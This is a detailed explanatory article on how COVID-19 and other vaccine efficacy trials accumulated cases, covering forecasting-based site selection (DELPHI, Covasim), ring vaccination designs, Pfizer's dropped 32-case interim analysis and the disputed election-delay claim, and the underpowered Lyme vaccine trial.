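AstraZeneca halted its trial in September after a participant in a different trial of the same vaccine developed transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The FDA allowed the trial to restart on 23 October, according to *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19*. By then Pfizer had given most of its participants their second dose. AstraZeneca's trial also had only 10,816 people on placebo, about half of Pfizer's number, because it split participants two to one between vaccine and placebo.

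Then other companies' vaccines became available, and from mid-December participants in the AstraZeneca trial could find out which injection they had received and get an authorised vaccine if they had been on placebo. Half of the placebo group had 71 days or less of blinded follow-up after the second dose. AstraZeneca already had an efficacy result from other trials. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021) reported it in an interim analysis of four studies in Britain, Brazil and South Africa.

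The timing of Janssen's main analysis probably depended on follow-up time rather than infections. The trial's rules required half the participants to have two months of follow-up. They also required at least 42 moderate or worse cases that began 28 days or more after vaccination, along with minimum numbers of severe cases and of cases in older people. At the cut-off on 22 January, the trial had 259 cases that began after day 28, six times the minimum. But only 54.7% of the participants in the main analysis had reached eight weeks of follow-up, just over the required half, so a faster epidemic would probably not have produced an earlier result.

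Janssen's total of 464 cases, 116 in the vaccine group and 348 in the placebo group, includes every case from day 14. It reflects the vaccine's lower efficacy as well as the infection rate. With a vaccine of 95% efficacy, the same exposure would have produced about 17 cases in the vaccine group, for a total of about 365. Starting the count soon after a single dose also raised the total, while excluding mild illness lowered it.

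Novavax began recruiting when Americans could already get other vaccines. Participants who wanted an authorised vaccine could ask which injection they had received. In April 2021, as Mena Lora and colleagues describe, the trial began a blinded crossover, in which placebo recipients received the vaccine and vaccine recipients received a placebo. This ended the original comparison between vaccine and placebo. The primary analysis had 77 cases, about half the planned number, but these were more than enough to clear the FDA's threshold because the vaccine's efficacy was 90%.

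The five trials differed in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of transmission. Comparisons within a single trial are better evidence, because the vaccine and the protocol stay the same. In Pfizer's trial, placebo recipients in Argentina fell ill at a rate of 101 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 68 in the United States. The Argentine figure is based on only 35 cases, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Still, if the whole placebo group had fallen ill at the Argentine rate, it would have reached its 162 cases in about three-quarters of the observation time.

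## Placing the trial where infections will occur

A sponsor can get results sooner by recruiting people who are likely to encounter the disease. In the accrual equation, doubling participants' daily risk adds as many cases as doubling enrolment, without requiring 30,000 more volunteers. The sponsor can forecast which regions will have outbreaks and open sites there, or wait for individual patients to appear and recruit the people around them.

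### Betting on a region

Sponsors need to choose sites using forecasts of infections months ahead, because a site needs a local investigator, ethics approval, contracts, trained staff and a supply of vaccine before it can enrol anyone. If a sponsor chooses a city at the peak of its outbreak, there may be few infections left by the time volunteers there can count as cases.

Suppose a sponsor can recruit in two regions. The daily risk will be one in 5,000 in one and one in 20,000 in the other, but nobody knows which is which. Splitting the volunteers evenly gives them an average risk of one in 8,000. Compared with that split, putting everyone in the riskier region shortens the wait for cases by 37.5%, while putting everyone in the other region makes it two and a half times as long. On average, concentrating the trial in one region is faster only if the forecast is right more than four times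 in five. A forecast that is right nine times in ten shortens the wait by an average of 19%.

The sponsor can limit the damage from a wrong choice by opening sites in both regions and shifting enrolment as the forecasts change. This costs more, because some sites will recruit few people. It also works only while the trial is still enrolling, because volunteers who have already joined in a town with few infections can't be moved.

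Better forecasts also help investigators choose sites. *Ensemble forecast modeling for the design of COVID-19 vaccine efficacy trials* (Dean, Pastore y Piontti and colleagues, 2020) recommended comparing possible sites using an ensemble, which combines projections from independent modelling groups. One group may overestimate how many infections go undetected while another underestimates it, so an average or median of their forecasts cancels some of the error. According to *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, ensembles have generally matched or beaten the individual models in them and are more consistent, although the best single model sometimes does better. In one comparison of forecasts for West Nile virus in the United States, a simple historical average beat the ensemble and most of the individual models.

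Combining models does little to correct errors they share. If every group assumes that schools will stay closed but the schools reopen, the median forecast will be wrong. Public health agencies also tend to use ensembles to forecast a few weeks ahead, which is too short for choosing sites but could help a sponsor decide where to enrol next week's volunteers.

### How Janssen used DELPHI

Janssen tried forecasting on a large scale in 2020. In May, four months before its trial was due to start, it began working with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Dimitris Bertsimas (Park, 2021, *Behind Covid-19 vaccine development*). *From predictions to prescriptions* (2020) had introduced the group's epidemic model, DELPHI.

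DELPHI extends a standard model known as SEIR, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious or recovered. The model calculates how many people move from one group to the next each day. In DELPHI, the number who become infected is roughly:

new infections per day = transmission rate × policy factor × susceptible people × infectious people ÷ population

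The basic SEIR model keeps transmission constant, whereas DELPHI lets it change as governments impose or lift restrictions and people change their behaviour. For example, a city of one million people, with 900,000 susceptible, 2,000 infectious and a transmission rate of 0.3 a day, would have 540 new infections a day without restrictions, when the policy factor is 1. A lockdown that halved the factor would cut new infections to 270 a day.

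DELPHI also has 11 groups instead of four. For example, it separates hospital patients who will recover from those who will die, because their stays differ in length. *Where to locate COVID-19 mass vaccination facilities?* (2021) describes two other additions, which account for infections that testing misses and for the falling death rate. Missed infections matter when choosing sites, because a region with little testing can report few cases while the virus is spreading widely.

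By June or July, the MIT group had added data on policies and behaviour, including mask-wearing, to its model. The model produced daily forecasts for 120 countries and all 50 US states, with a range of infection outcomes for each place under different government responses, from no restrictions to severe ones. Janssen's data scientists supplied figures on cases, hospital admissions, deaths and testing, down to county level where they could get them. Local investigators also influenced the choice of sites. The trial eventually ran in the United States, South Africa and six Latin American countries.

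*Data-Driven COVID-19 Vaccine Development for Janssen* reports that the DELPHI model identified hotspots with more than 90% accuracy, shortened the trial by six to eight weeks (about 33%) and reduced enrolment by 15,000 people (about 25%). Johnson & Johnson also said that its choice of sites had made the trial significantly faster. These figures are worth checking against the trial's records, because Janssen funded the study and the researchers who built the model were evaluating their own work.

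### Testing the claimed saving

The size of the saving depends on what would have happened without DELPHI. *2022 Edelman Finalist*, a page from INFORMS, the professional society that shortlisted the project for an award, puts the saving at about six weeks relative to the trial's original timeline. The enrolment figure also appears to be measured against the original plan. In September 2020, NIH's *Fourth large-scale COVID-19 vaccine trial begins in the United States* announced a trial of up to 60,000 people. Janssen enrolled 44,325, about 15,700 fewer.

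A plan made before the autumn is a poor baseline, because comparing against it credits DELPHI with anything that raised infections above expectations. A fairer baseline would be a trial run in the same months at sites chosen without the model.

Infections surged in late 2020 in all eight countries where Janssen was recruiting, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Ad26.COV2.S* (2021), Janssen Biotech's briefing document for the FDA's advisers. Janssen cut its enrolment target from 60,000 to about 40,000 because incidence was much higher than it had assumed. Well-chosen sites would also have raised incidence, so DELPHI may have helped. But Moderna's trial also reached its target more than two months earlier than planners had expected, which suggests that the surge alone could have produced much of the improvement.

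The surge also makes the 90% accuracy figure hard to interpret. If eight in ten candidate cities became hotspots that autumn, a sponsor choosing at random would have been right 80% of the time. Some of the trial's locations also produced few cases. Janssen Biotech lists only three confirmed cases among about 2,600 placebo and vaccine recipients in Chile, Peru and Mexico. Late enrolment could explain that as easily as poor forecasting.

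The date of the main analysis depended on safety follow-up rather than the number of cases. The trial's target was 154 cases, and its statistical method allowed repeated checks for success from the 20th case onwards. By the cut-off on 22 January 2021, the trial had 468 confirmed cases, all but four of them moderate or worse. Janssen Biotech ran the analysis when median follow-up reached eight weeks, which the FDA accepted as equivalent to two months.

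Less carefully chosen sites would probably have provided enough cases by then. Janssen's placebo recipients had an infection rate of about 198 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 73 in Pfizer's trial. At Pfizer's rate, Janssen would have had roughly 170 cases instead of 464. About 95 of them would have begun after day 28, more than twice the 42 its rules required. These estimates are rough because the two trials defined cases differently. They may also be too low for ordinary sites by late January, because most of Pfizer's data came from before the winter peak.

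High incidence could still have saved time by allowing Janssen to run a smaller trial. The analysis had to wait until half the participants had eight weeks of follow-up, so in a trial of 60,000, the earliest date would have depended on when the 30,000th person joined. In the actual trial, it depended on roughly the 22,000th, who received an injection around 25 November. The other half joined within the next 58 days, at an average of at least 380 a day. At that pace, Janssen would have needed at most about three more weeks to reach 30,000 participants. This saving is half the lowest claimed for DELPHI and was partly due to the autumn wave.

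DELPHI was one of several models Janssen consulted, and the company also considered logistics, feasibility and how soon each site could enrol people. Forecasting plausibly helped somewhat, but the evidence does not support crediting DELPHI with saving six to eight weeks.

The additional cases made the efficacy estimate more precise, even if they did not bring the analysis forward. With 464 cases, the 95% interval ran from 59% to 73%. With 154 cases and the same split between vaccine and placebo groups, it would have run from about 52% to 77%. The South African sites also provided early evidence about a new variant, which accounted for 94.5% of sequenced cases there.

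The high infection rate also caused a practical problem. Janssen's protocol required a central laboratory to confirm each positive test, which took an average of 14 days, and longer in some countries. At the time of the analysis, about a third of the trial's 682 cases with a positive test from any laboratory were missing from the confirmed total. A backlog like that could have delayed the result in a trial that was short of cases.

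### How forecasts go wrong

Covasim, another of the models Janssen consulted, performed poorly. It simulates individual people and their contacts at home, at school, at work and in the community. Between June and August 2020, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues used it to forecast infections in 72 places for 15 September to 31 October, when Janssen planned to begin enrolling. They later checked these forecasts in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (2023).

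The team simulated five scenarios for each place. In most places, one scenario left restrictions unchanged and the others relaxed them, raising transmission by 10% or 20% after six or ten weeks. The forecast range ran from the lowest result to the highest, and the number of diagnosed cases fell within it in only 27 of the 72 places.

In Paris, the model projected that between 0.41% and 0.52% of the population would test positive over 30 days, but the recorded figure was 3.70%. New York counted as a success, but the team had forecast between 741 and 416,358 infections, a range so wide that it would hardly help a sponsor decide whether to open a site.

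Government policy was the main difficulty in forecasting. The team got 25 of 51 forecasts right when it correctly anticipated whether and roughly when restrictions would change, but only 2 of 21 when it didn't. Small errors in estimating transmission grow quickly because each infection leads to others. If people pass on the virus about five days after catching it, a 10% increase in transmission produces 2.6 times as many daily infections after seven weeks, and a 20% increase produces 6.2 times as many.

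Modellers can't predict a mayor's policy decisions by improving their mathematics. Even when forecasts assumed the right policy, about half failed, possibly because people responded to the rules differently from before.

A sponsor choosing trial sites only needs to know which places will have the most infections, which is easier than predicting how many each will have. In 78% of the failed forecasts, the model underestimated infections. Paris would have been an excellent place to recruit despite its bad forecast. A sponsor relying on these forecasts would have risked overlooking good sites more often than choosing sites with few infections, although the study did not test how well the model ranked sites.

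### Recruiting around each patient

Investigators can avoid forecasting regional outbreaks by recruiting people who have just been near an infected person. In a ring vaccination trial, staff identify a newly confirmed patient's contacts, and usually those people's contacts, and invite them to join. This ring of people faces a high risk of infection over the next few weeks, wherever the patient lives.

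The best-known example is the 2015 Ebola trial in Guinea, *Ebola ça Suffit!* ("Ebola, that's enough!"). The investigators randomly assigned whole rings to have their eligible members vaccinated either immediately or 21 days later, and used no placebo. They measured efficacy by comparing illnesses that began at least 10 days after randomisation between the two groups.

Henao-Restrepo and colleagues published interim results in *The Lancet* in July 2015. The analysis covered 7,651 people in 90 rings recruited between 1 April and 20 July. The 48 rings assigned to immediate vaccination had no cases from day 10 onwards, while the 42 delayed rings had 16. Estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.7% to 100%.

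The 16 cases provided less evidence than 16 unrelated illnesses would have, because one infected person could infect several others in the same ring. The cases occurred in seven rings, all in the delayed group. If the vaccine had no effect, the chance of this was about one in 280. That is strong evidence of protection, but 16 independent cases would have been far less likely to all occur in the delayed group by chance.

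Randomising whole rings can also introduce bias. Staff and participants in Guinea knew which rings were getting the vaccine immediately, which could have affected who agreed to take part or how closely staff watched for symptoms. Investigators can reduce this bias by randomising individuals within each ring and giving some of them a placebo.

In *Quantifying Efficiency Gains of Innovative Designs of Two-Arm Vaccine Trials for COVID-19*, Johnson, Jackson and colleagues (2021) tested that approach in simulated communities of about 1,000 people linked through homes, workplaces and brief encounters. They ran 10,000 trials of each design with a vaccine of 70% efficacy. Each trial needed about 24 counted cases, enough to test whether the vaccine worked at all but not whether its efficacy exceeded 30%. They followed each participant for 25 days and initially excluded anyone who fell ill in the first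 nine.

Researchers compared ring recruitment with random recruitment. They then kept ring recruitment and changed how the trial handled early illnesses and assigned people to the two groups.

| Change | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit rings instead of random people | 11,275 participants, 74% power | 1,929 participants, 73% power |
| Give early cases partial weight instead of excluding them | 2,083 participants, 75% power | 2,136 participants, 82% power |
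| Assign more people to whichever group is doing better (Thompson sampling) | 91 days, 82% power | 81 days, 74% power |

Ring recruitment reduced the number of participants by 83% with almost no loss of power. Once cases began to count toward the analysis, placebo recipients in the rings fell ill at a rate of roughly 400 per 1,000 person-years, about twice the average in Janssen's trial. But the weekly rate at Janssen's South African sites peaked above 500, so a trial in a hotspot can reach a similar rate without rings if it is timed well.

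Partial weighting uses information that a fixed cut-off discards. Someone who falls ill soon after vaccination may have been infected just before or just after the vaccine took effect. Johnson and colleagues used the incubation period to estimate the probability that infection came after the vaccine took effect, so an ambiguous illness might count as half a case. This raised power by seven percentage points and moved the average efficacy estimate from 58% to 64%, closer to the true 70%.

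The adaptive method saved ten days but reduced power. Every 25 days, it adjusted the share of new participants assigned to the vaccine, up to 80%, based on the probability that the vaccine was better. The trial could also stop early once that probability reached 99%. The uneven groups provided less information, and the researchers had to correct for changes in the infection rate over time. Otherwise, if infections fell while more people were getting the vaccine, the vaccine would look better than it was.

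A trial with fewer participants is not necessarily faster. The simulation enrolled an average of 32 people a day, so filling the rings would take about two months. At the pace of Pfizer's trial, a sponsor could recruit 11,275 people at random in four weeks. Rings are most useful when a disease is rare, vaccine doses are scarce or investigators can't recruit on that scale.

Ring trials also require fast contact tracing. Johnson and colleagues assumed that staff would take an average of ten days to confirm a patient's infection, find the contacts and enrol the whole ring. COVID-19 symptoms often appear about five days after infection, and people can spread the virus before then, so many contacts would be infected before vaccination could help them. The simulated ring trials needed an average of 45 confirmed cases to reach the 24 that counted, compared with 34 under random recruitment. Ebola's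 longer incubation period gave the Guinea team more time.

The simulated conditions also favoured contact tracing. Household and workplace contacts accounted for about 90% of potential transmission between people, and the other 10% came from brief encounters that a patient would not remember. If more people catch a disease from strangers on buses or in bars, tracers will miss more people at risk. The model also assumed that everyone with symptoms would report them and every test would be accurate.

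Johnson and colleagues did not expect their design to suit a two-dose COVID-19 vaccine, because most infections in a ring would occur before the second dose. If a trial waited as long as Moderna's to start counting cases, the high-risk period around the original patient would usually have passed before counting began. A single-dose vaccine such as Janssen's was a better candidate, if health services could trace contacts within days during a surge.

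## Deciding when to look at the data

An interim analysis can save a sponsor months of waiting if its vaccine is very effective, but it also gives a weak vaccine another chance to pass by luck. The timing of the first look in Pfizer's trial led to a political dispute that was still going on five years later.

### How an interim analysis works

The protocol lists in advance the case counts at which the data monitoring committee will look. Each look then follows roughly the same steps:

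1. Blinded staff count confirmed cases.
2. When the total reaches the planned number, they set a cutoff date, check the records and write an account of each illness for a doctor to sign.
3. A small statistical team, kept apart from everyone else running the trial, matches the cases to the list of who received what.
4. The committee compares the split with the thresholds in the protocol and reviews the side effects in each group.
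5. It tells the company whether the trial has succeeded, should continue or should stop.

In Pfizer's trial, the case data were ready on 5 or 6 November 2020. The committee met on the morning of Sunday 8 November, and the chief executive, Albert Bourla, learned the outcome that afternoon. Pfizer announced only that efficacy was above 90%. Kathrin Jansen, Pfizer's head of vaccine research, and Ugur Sahin of BioNTech told Science that they had not received the exact numbers.

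The announcement still gave outsiders a fair idea of the result. With groups of equal size, efficacy above 90% meant the vaccine group had at most 8 of the 94 cases. Even with 8, the lower bound would have been about 80%, far above the 30% the FDA required.

Keeping the split of cases from the company protects the rest of the trial. Staff who knew the vaccine was working might investigate a vaccinated participant's cough less carefully, or change the case definition to suit the product. The committee also checks for harm, which is a reason to have independent people look at the data even if nobody expects early success.

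### Why each look needs a stricter threshold

In a single test at the usual 2.5% standard, a vaccine with only 30% efficacy has a one in 40 chance of passing by luck. If the committee applies the same standard at five equally spaced looks and declares success the first time the vaccine passes, the chance of a false success rises to about 7%. Five separate trials would have a higher chance of at least one false success, about 12%, because their results would be independent, whereas each look includes all the cases from the previous ones and so tends to give a similar result.

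Statisticians correct for this by dividing the permitted 2.5% risk of false success among the looks. If they use the same standard at each of five equally spaced looks, each look can allow a risk of only about 0.8%. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule from the Marburg design, the first of the five looks requires a result that a vaccine with 30% efficacy would produce about once in 400,000 trials, but the last look can still allow a risk of about 2.1%.

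Pfizer's plan was less strict at the start. At 32 cases, an ordinary single test would allow up to 7 in the vaccine group, and a vaccine with 30% efficacy would do at least that well about 1.8% of the time. Pfizer allowed at most 6, which lowers that probability to about 0.6%.

An early success also tends to exaggerate a vaccine's efficacy. A vaccine with 60% efficacy could pass at 32 cases only if its estimated efficacy were 76.9% or higher, which would be at least 16.9 percentage points too high. This is one reason to keep counting cases after the first good result.

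### Stopping for success or for futility

"Stopping for success" usually means that the main question has an answer, but follow-up continues. Pfizer planned to continue to 164 cases after a successful interim look and to monitor participants for two years after their second dose. The committee can also recommend telling participants which injection they had and offering the vaccine to those on placebo. This helps the volunteers but gradually removes the comparison group.

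A committee can recommend stopping for futility when the trial has little chance of reaching its efficacy target. This spares participants further injections of a poor vaccine and frees trial sites for another candidate. But if the committee looks at the data very early, a run of bad luck can lead it to reject a useful vaccine.

If the rule is to abandon any vaccine whose estimated efficacy is below 15%, a vaccine with a true efficacy of 50% would fail about 8% of the time at 32 cases, but only about 2% of the time at 62. Waiting for the additional 30 cases makes less difference for a vaccine with 95% efficacy, which would almost certainly pass at 32.

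### From 32 cases to 94

Pfizer planned its first look at the data after 32 cases, earlier than most companies. Several others planned to start at about 50, and some outside experts thought 32 was too few. According to Jansen, the FDA had "strongly recommended" changing Pfizer's plan.

In mid-October the companies had not yet confirmed 32 cases, but daily cases among participants were rising quickly, and the companies expected to reach 62 soon after 32. They told Science that waiting for 62 would give the analysis more statistical power, lower the efficacy the vaccine had to show and reduce the risk of a futility result by chance. Sahin had argued for looking at 32 cases because the next 30 might take months, but that argument weakened as the autumn wave grew.

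If the companies confirmed the 32nd case before the FDA agreed to the change, their existing protocol would require them to analyze the data and report the result to the agency. Securities rules might also require them to publish it. They avoided this by storing nasal swabs from participants with suspected COVID-19 without testing them. Cases couldn't be confirmed without a test, so the count would stay below 32.

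Fortune (2020) also reported the pause, citing William Gruber, who led Pfizer's clinical vaccine research. In a STAT news report reproduced by the patient-advocacy organisation NATAP, Gruber dated the decision to late October and said that the FDA knew about it. The remaining events followed within two weeks:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October | Bourla says the trial does not yet have 32 cases |
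| 29 October | Pfizer revises the protocol to remove the 32-case look |
| 3 November | US election day; the FDA agrees to the changes, according to Science |
| 4 November | The laboratory resumes testing, according to Gruber |
| 8 November | The committee meets and reviews 94 cases |
| 9 November | The companies announce efficacy above 90% |

Pfizer (2020) announced that it had dropped a planned look at the data and set a new minimum of 62 cases. Tests of stored and new swabs had brought the total well past that minimum by the time the committee met.

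Dropping an interim analysis does not make a false success more likely if the people who drop it haven't seen how the cases split between vaccine and placebo, because it only removes one of the vaccine's chances to pass. If executives had known the split at 32 cases, they could have chosen whichever rule favoured their product, so it made sense to settle the change before anyone ran the analysis. The companies could also have avoided this problem by keeping the original rule and analysing the data at 32 cases.

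### The accusation of political delay

On the evening of 9 November, President Trump accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding back the result until after the election. Jansen and Sahin denied that politics had played any part. Sahin said the FDA had never hinted at concern about the election and that the companies had decided on their own to change the protocol.

The accusation returned in 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee (2025) relayed GSK's account in a letter to Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer vaccine scientist who had moved to GSK, a rival company, in 2021. According to GSK, Dormitzer spoke to one of its senior legal executives three times in November 2024. He allegedly said that Pfizer's three most senior research leaders had been involved in deliberately slowing clinical testing so that it would not finish before the election result.

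GSK said Dormitzer had been clear that Pfizer slowed the work before it would have to disclose a result, and did not hide a completed one. Aboulenein and Erman report for Reuters that GSK described him as "visibly upset" and said he had asked to move to Canada soon after Trump's re-election. Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* reports that, according to GSK, Dormitzer did not implicate Bourla.

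This is a second-hand account from a competitor, and Dormitzer rejects it. He told Reuters that he and his colleagues had tried to get the vaccine authorised as early as possible. After the committee subpoenaed his testimony, he wrote to its members calling the allegation a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025).

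Part of GSK's account nevertheless matches what the companies said openly in 2020. They stopped confirming cases to avoid producing a result that they would have to report. Whether they also wanted to avoid a result before the election remains in dispute.

Pfizer had a commercial reason not to wait. Moderna's trial had reached 95 cases by 7 November, so a delay could have let Moderna announce first. This makes the political explanation less likely, though it doesn't rule it out.

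### When did the 62nd case occur?

The strongest documentary argument that Pfizer deliberately delayed its results relies on case dates. In *Pfizer accused of delaying vaccine results to sway 2020 election*, Demasi quotes Jeyanthi Kunadhasan, an Australian anaesthetist and critic of the vaccine who studied trial records released after a court case. Kunadhasan says Pfizer had passed 63 cases by 22 October, 12 days before the election.

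Her earlier article in The Spectator Australia gives a later date. There she dated the 170 cases in the final analysis by diagnosis, or by swab for the few participants whose diagnosis date was missing. By that method, the trial reached 62 cases "well into the last week of October" and 95 by 31 October.

The choice of date matters because confirming a case takes several days. A participant might fall ill on a Monday, have a swab on Wednesday and receive a laboratory result the following week. Staff then have to check that the illness qualifies as a case. An analyst with the finished records can date the case to Monday, but the company couldn't have counted it until the following week at the earliest.

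Counted by swab date, the 32nd case in the released records appears to fall on about 8 October and the 62nd on about 21 October. The second date is close to Kunadhasan's 22 October, though Demasi's article doesn't explain how Kunadhasan dated the cases. Neither count shows when the laboratory confirmed the cases. Her earlier method gives 95 diagnoses by 31 October, when, according to Gruber, the laboratory had stopped confirming cases.

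Bourla's statement of 27 October could therefore have been accurate even if more than 62 participants had already fallen ill. But if it was accurate, a swab taken on 8 October was still unconfirmed 19 days later. A pause that began in late October explains this delay only if testing was already slow, which is plausible because Janssen's central laboratory took an average of 14 days. If testing was not slow, either the pause began earlier than Gruber said or the company's count was wrong.

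How much the pause mattered also depends on the laboratory's speed. If the laboratory had confirmed the 21 October swab within three days and the committee had met four days later, a 62-case result would have been ready around 28 October. If confirmation had taken 14 days, the committee would have met around 8 November, as it actually did.

The original 32-case look would probably have come before the election. Adding 14 days for testing and four for preparation to the swab date of 8 October gives 26 October. If the swab dates are right, dropping that look probably moved the first efficacy result from October to November.

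The public records support the claim that enough participants had fallen ill for an analysis before election day, and they show that the companies deliberately left swabs untested. They don't establish when the company knew it had 32 or 62 confirmed cases, or that it had an electoral motive. The laboratory's dated results and its written instructions to stop testing would be better evidence on the timing than another count of when people fell ill.

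### Did safety follow-up set the submission date?

Even a successful look in October would not have allowed Pfizer to apply for authorisation immediately. On 6 October, the FDA published guidance asking for a median of at least two months of safety follow-up after the last dose, which meant that at least half the participants had to be two months past their final injection. Most vaccine-related side effects occur within those two months, according to Science, which also reported that the Trump administration had tried to block the change.

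The two-month rule applied to emergency use authorisation, the temporary permission that the companies were seeking. It didn't prevent them from publishing an efficacy result. An announcement alone could have affected voters, so the rule is a poor answer to the accusation about the election.

But the rule does explain when Pfizer applied. In mid-October, Bourla moved the earliest filing date to mid-November, according to KFF Health News' *No Vaccine Application From Pfizer Before The Election, CEO Says* (2020). He named the third week of November in his open letter of 16 October, when the trial had not yet confirmed 32 cases. On 9 November, when Pfizer had the efficacy result, it still expected to reach the safety milestone in the third week of the month.

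The data cutoff for the application was 14 November. In its briefing document for the FDA's advisers, Pfizer (2020) reported a median of two months' follow-up among about 38,000 participants. The FDA received the application on 20 November, according to its *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020).

An earlier efficacy result would not have moved that date much. Even if the committee had declared success on 28 October, Pfizer would have had to wait until about 14 November for the follow-up and then prepare the application. Storing the swabs could therefore have delayed the news that the vaccine worked without delaying the application.

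With prompt testing, a submission on 20 November would still have been possible if the infection rate had been half as high throughout the trial. The 62nd case would then have occurred when the real trial had about 124, which was around 6 November on a rough reading of the case dates. At a third of the actual rate, the 62nd case would have come after the 14 November cutoff, and the wait for infections would have determined the submission date instead.

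Pfizer did not need the last 76 of its 170 cases to apply for authorization. The FDA's standard allowed success at an interim analysis, and Pfizer had said it would apply soon after reaching the safety milestone while the trial continued to 164 cases. Cases and follow-up can look equally important because the final count also came from the 14 November cutoff.

Without the two-month requirement, Pfizer might have applied sooner. It actually applied six days after the final data cutoff. The FDA gave 4 November as the cutoff for the 94-case analysis, so the same interval would have meant an application around 10 November. With a 62-case result in late October, Pfizer could have applied about three weeks before the actual date. These estimates assume that the manufacturing data the FDA also required were ready, which is uncertain.

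The median participant among those 38,000 had a second dose in mid-September or slightly later, and so must have joined around the end of August, about a month after the trial began. To reach the safety milestone earlier, Pfizer would have had to recruit more people in those first weeks, as more infections in October would not have helped.

The wait provided useful but limited safety evidence. About 19,000 of the 38,000 participants had received the vaccine, and roughly 9,500 of them had at least two months of follow-up. If none of those 9,500 people develops a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true risk is below about one in 3,200. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would probably not appear even if the trial followed everyone for a year.

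### What the early result left unknown

The November result showed that the vaccine worked well soon after the second dose, but not how long protection would last. At the 14 November cutoff, even the first recruits were less than three months past their second dose, so nobody could have measured efficacy at four or six months, even with better statistics or more frequent looks at the data.

By 13 March 2021, the trial had 927 cases among participants with no sign of earlier infection, 77 in the vaccine group and 850 in the placebo group. That was more than five times the November total, and it now included participants aged 12 to 15. Overall efficacy was 91.3%, with an interval from 89.0% to 93.2%. The longer follow-up also showed a decline over time:

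| Time since second dose | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days to under 2 months | 96.2% | 93.3% to 98.1% |
| 2 months to under 4 months | 90.1% | 86.6% to 92.9% |
| 4 months or more | 83.7% | 74.7% to 89.9% |

The fall in efficacy from 96.2% to 83.7% means that a vaccinated person's risk rose from about 4% of a placebo recipient's risk to about 16%.

Some of the fall in efficacy could be a statistical effect. Placebo recipients who catch the virus without noticing gain some immunity, which makes the vaccine look less effective. In the trial's data, earlier infection appeared to give about 73% protection. If 5% of the placebo group had silent infections, the group's illness rate would fall by about 4%. That would lower an efficacy of 96% by less than half a percentage point. Silent infections on that scale can't explain the decline, so most of it probably reflects fading protection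 or some other change over the winter.

The evidence on severe disease also improved. In November, the trial had only 10 severe cases after the first dose, one in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group. That gives an efficacy of 89%, with an interval from about 20% to almost 100%. A health minister could reasonably have believed that the vaccine prevented severe illness, but these cases alone did not prove strong protection. At the March cutoff, efficacy against severe disease was 96.7%, with an interval from 80.3% to 99.9%.

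The early success also made longer-term protection harder to measure. From December 2020, participants aged 16 or over could learn which injection they had received once they became eligible for vaccination under national or local rules, and Pfizer offered the vaccine to those who had received the placebo. By the March cutoff, only 8% of the vaccine group and 6% of the placebo group had completed six months of blinded follow-up after their second dose.

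## When the cases do not come

Pfizer and Moderna reached their case targets sooner than expected because infections surged in the autumn of 2020. Trials of later vaccines against Lyme disease, norovirus and Sudan virus (a relative of Ebola virus) had too few cases. In 2026, an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo produced thousands of cases before anyone began testing a vaccine's efficacy there.

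### Recognising a shortage

A shortage shows up first in the running total of cases, which the sponsor can see even while blinded. A vaccine that works better than expected also lowers that total, but this can explain only part of a large shortfall. Planners who assume 60% efficacy expect 40 cases in the vaccine group for every 100 in the placebo group. A perfect vaccine would prevent those 40 and leave the total 29% below the forecast. If the total is 50% below the forecast, the placebo group must also have had fewer cases than planned. The disease may be scarce, or volunteers may be cautious or not reporting their symptoms.

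The sponsor can follow participants for longer, enrol more people, open sites where the disease is spreading or change which illnesses count. The people deciding on these changes must not have seen how the cases split between the groups, as with Pfizer's dropped interim look. The sponsor can also analyse the cases it has and ask regulators to accept a less certain answer, as Pfizer and its French partner Valneva did with their Lyme disease vaccine.

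### How a 73% effective vaccine missed its target

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from tick bites. Pfizer and Valneva's vaccine prompts the body to make antibodies. When a tick feeds on a vaccinated person, it swallows these antibodies, which stop the bacteria from leaving the tick. Investigators cannot deliberately infect healthy volunteers, according to Vidal's *Maladie de Lyme*, so they have to wait for infected ticks to bite participants.

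The companies called their Phase 3 trial VALOR (Vaccine Against Lyme for Outdoor Recreationists) and looked for people likely to be bitten by ticks. The registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *An Efficacy, Safety, Tolerability, Immunogenicity, and Lot-Consistency Clinical Trial*, lists as examples foresters, landscapers, hikers, gardeners and people whose dogs bring home ticks. The trial included 9,437 people aged five and over in the United States, Canada and Europe, and assigned half of them to a placebo.

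In March 2026, Pfizer and Valneva (2026) announced the results of two analyses planned in advance. The main analysis counted cases from 28 days after the fourth dose, and the other counted them from the day after that dose. Success required a lower bound above 20%.

| Cases counted from | Efficacy | 95% interval | Estimated cases (vaccine : placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days after dose four (main analysis) | 73.2% | 15.8% to 93.5% | 4 : 15 |
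| 1 day after dose four | 74.8% | 21.7% to 93.9% | 4 : 16 |

The case counts in the last column are estimated from the intervals; the companies did not publish them. With groups of equal size, 4 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group give an efficacy of 73.3% and an exact interval from about 16% to 94%, which is almost what the companies reported. Other splits with a similar efficacy do not fit, because the lower bound would be below zero with 3 and 11 cases and about 27% with 5 and 19.

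If these estimates are right, the two analyses differed by one placebo case, which was enough to move the lower bound across 20%. With 19 cases in total, the trial could have passed only if three or fewer were in the vaccine group, for an estimated efficacy of at least 81%. With 20 cases, it could have passed with four in the vaccine group.

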